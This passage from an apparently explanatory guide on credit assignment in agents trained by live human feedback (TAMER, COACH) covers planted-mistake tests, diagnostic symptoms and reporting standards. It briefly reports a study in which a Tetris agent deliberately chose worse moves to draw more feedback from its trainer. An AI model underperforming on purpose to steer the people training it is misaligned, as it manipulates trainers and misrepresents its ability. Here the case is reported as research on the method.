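3. Train the copy on the trainer's signals.
4. For each step from one second before the mistake to two seconds after it, calculate how much the predicted judgment fell.
5. Average the results over many mistakes.

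Predictions should fall most at the planted mistake. If the largest fall comes two steps later, the assumed delay is probably about two steps too short. If predictions fall by similar amounts over a long stretch, the system is spreading credit too widely or the feedback model can't tell those steps apart. A COACH agent has no feedback model, so the builder should look at its action probabilities instead.

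As a control, the builder can repeat the training with the same signals moved to random times. If the agent still makes the mistake less often, that drop doesn't depend on when the trainer pressed the key. On a robot that acts many times a second, the mistake has to last long enough for the trainer to see it. A half-second mistake on the TurtleBot spans 15 steps, so the test can show whether credit reaches those steps as a group but not which of them the trainer noticed.

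Planted mistakes can change how people give feedback. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had a Tetris agent choose moves it rated lower whenever its trainer gave feedback less often. This made people give more feedback, though the effect on the agent's learning was unclear. Planting mistakes on a schedule that doesn't depend on the trainer's behavior avoids rewarding her for staying silent.

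In another experiment, Knox and colleagues told 27 people that they were teaching a Tetris-playing agent and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording. This made little difference to how often people gave feedback or how well the agents learned. The result gives some support to using recordings to show people planted mistakes that would be unsafe on a real robot. But people had plenty of time to judge each Tetris move, so the result may not hold for a fast agent.

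### Symptoms and their causes

Misplaced credit can cause recognizable problems, but each of them can also have another cause.

| Symptom | How misplaced credit causes it | Another possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent avoids good recoveries | "Bad" for the mistake reaches the recovery | The trainer dislikes the recovery | Pause between the mistake and the recovery |
| The agent does the right thing one step late | Praise reaches the following step | A programming error or slow equipment | Use a simulated trainer with no delay |
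| Learning works only at low speed | The delay covers more steps at high speed | Fast behavior is harder to judge or control | Have the trainer mark each signal's target afterwards |
| Results differ by trainer | The assumed delay suits some people better | Some people teach better | Retrain with each person's own delay |

**Punished recoveries.** If the agent stops for two seconds after a planted mistake, a "bad" for the mistake will usually arrive during the stop, and a "bad" for the recovery will arrive later. The trainer should be used to such stops, or she may judge the stop itself. She may also think the recovery was bad. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as an agent improves, but had not tested this. *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (2020) studies contrast effects, in which people's feedback depends on what they saw earlier.

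A small programming error can look like a delay. In TAMER's published algorithm, the agent reads the feedback, updates the model using the action it has just taken, and then chooses its next action. If a programmer puts the update after the choice, every signal goes to an action that the trainer has not yet seen. The agent will then learn one step late even if a simulated trainer responds instantly. On a physical robot, the builder should also compare the log with a video, because slow sensors or motors can pair an action with the wrong state.

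If an agent learns only at low speed, the builder can test whether credit assignment is the problem. The trainer gives live feedback at full speed, then watches the recording and marks the moment each signal referred to. The builder trains one agent with the usual credit calculation and another that gives all the credit to the marked moments. Both agents get the same signals, so if only the second learns, credit assignment was the problem. If neither learns, the trainer's judgments may be unreliable at that speed, or the task may be too hard.

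Knox and Stone used one delay distribution for all their Mountain Car trainers, so either timing or teaching skill could explain the gap between the best and worst trainers. To tell which, a builder can retrain agents from everyone's recorded signals, first with a shared delay, then with each person's own delay, and finally with someone else's. If the gap narrows with people's own delays but not with someone else's, timing is a likely explanation.

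### What a study should report

Readers can only judge or repeat a study's credit assignment if it reports the following:

- **Timestamps.** The log should show when each action became visible and when each signal arrived, on the same clock.
- **System latency.** The study should give the average and how much it varies.
- **Assumed delay.** The study should give the full distribution, shift or window, the length of a time step in milliseconds, and the point from which it measures the delay.
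- **How the researchers chose the delay.** They may have measured it, borrowed it or tuned it. If they tuned it, they should list every value they tried and test the chosen one on new sessions.
- **Trainers and agents.** The study should give the number of trainers, say whether they knew the algorithm, and show results for each person. It should also report the variation between trained agents separately from the variation between test episodes.

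Even careful papers leave out some of the details needed to check credit assignment. Knox and Stone report the Mountain Car step length, the delay distribution, the research behind the distribution's lower limit and the number of trainers, but not the system latency. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* lists the windows its researchers tried, but not the person's reaction time. Mathewson and Pilarski report results from 13 people and from simulated trainers, which helps readers see where the simulation falls short. Publishing the raw log would help most, because other researchers could recalculate the credit with a different delay.
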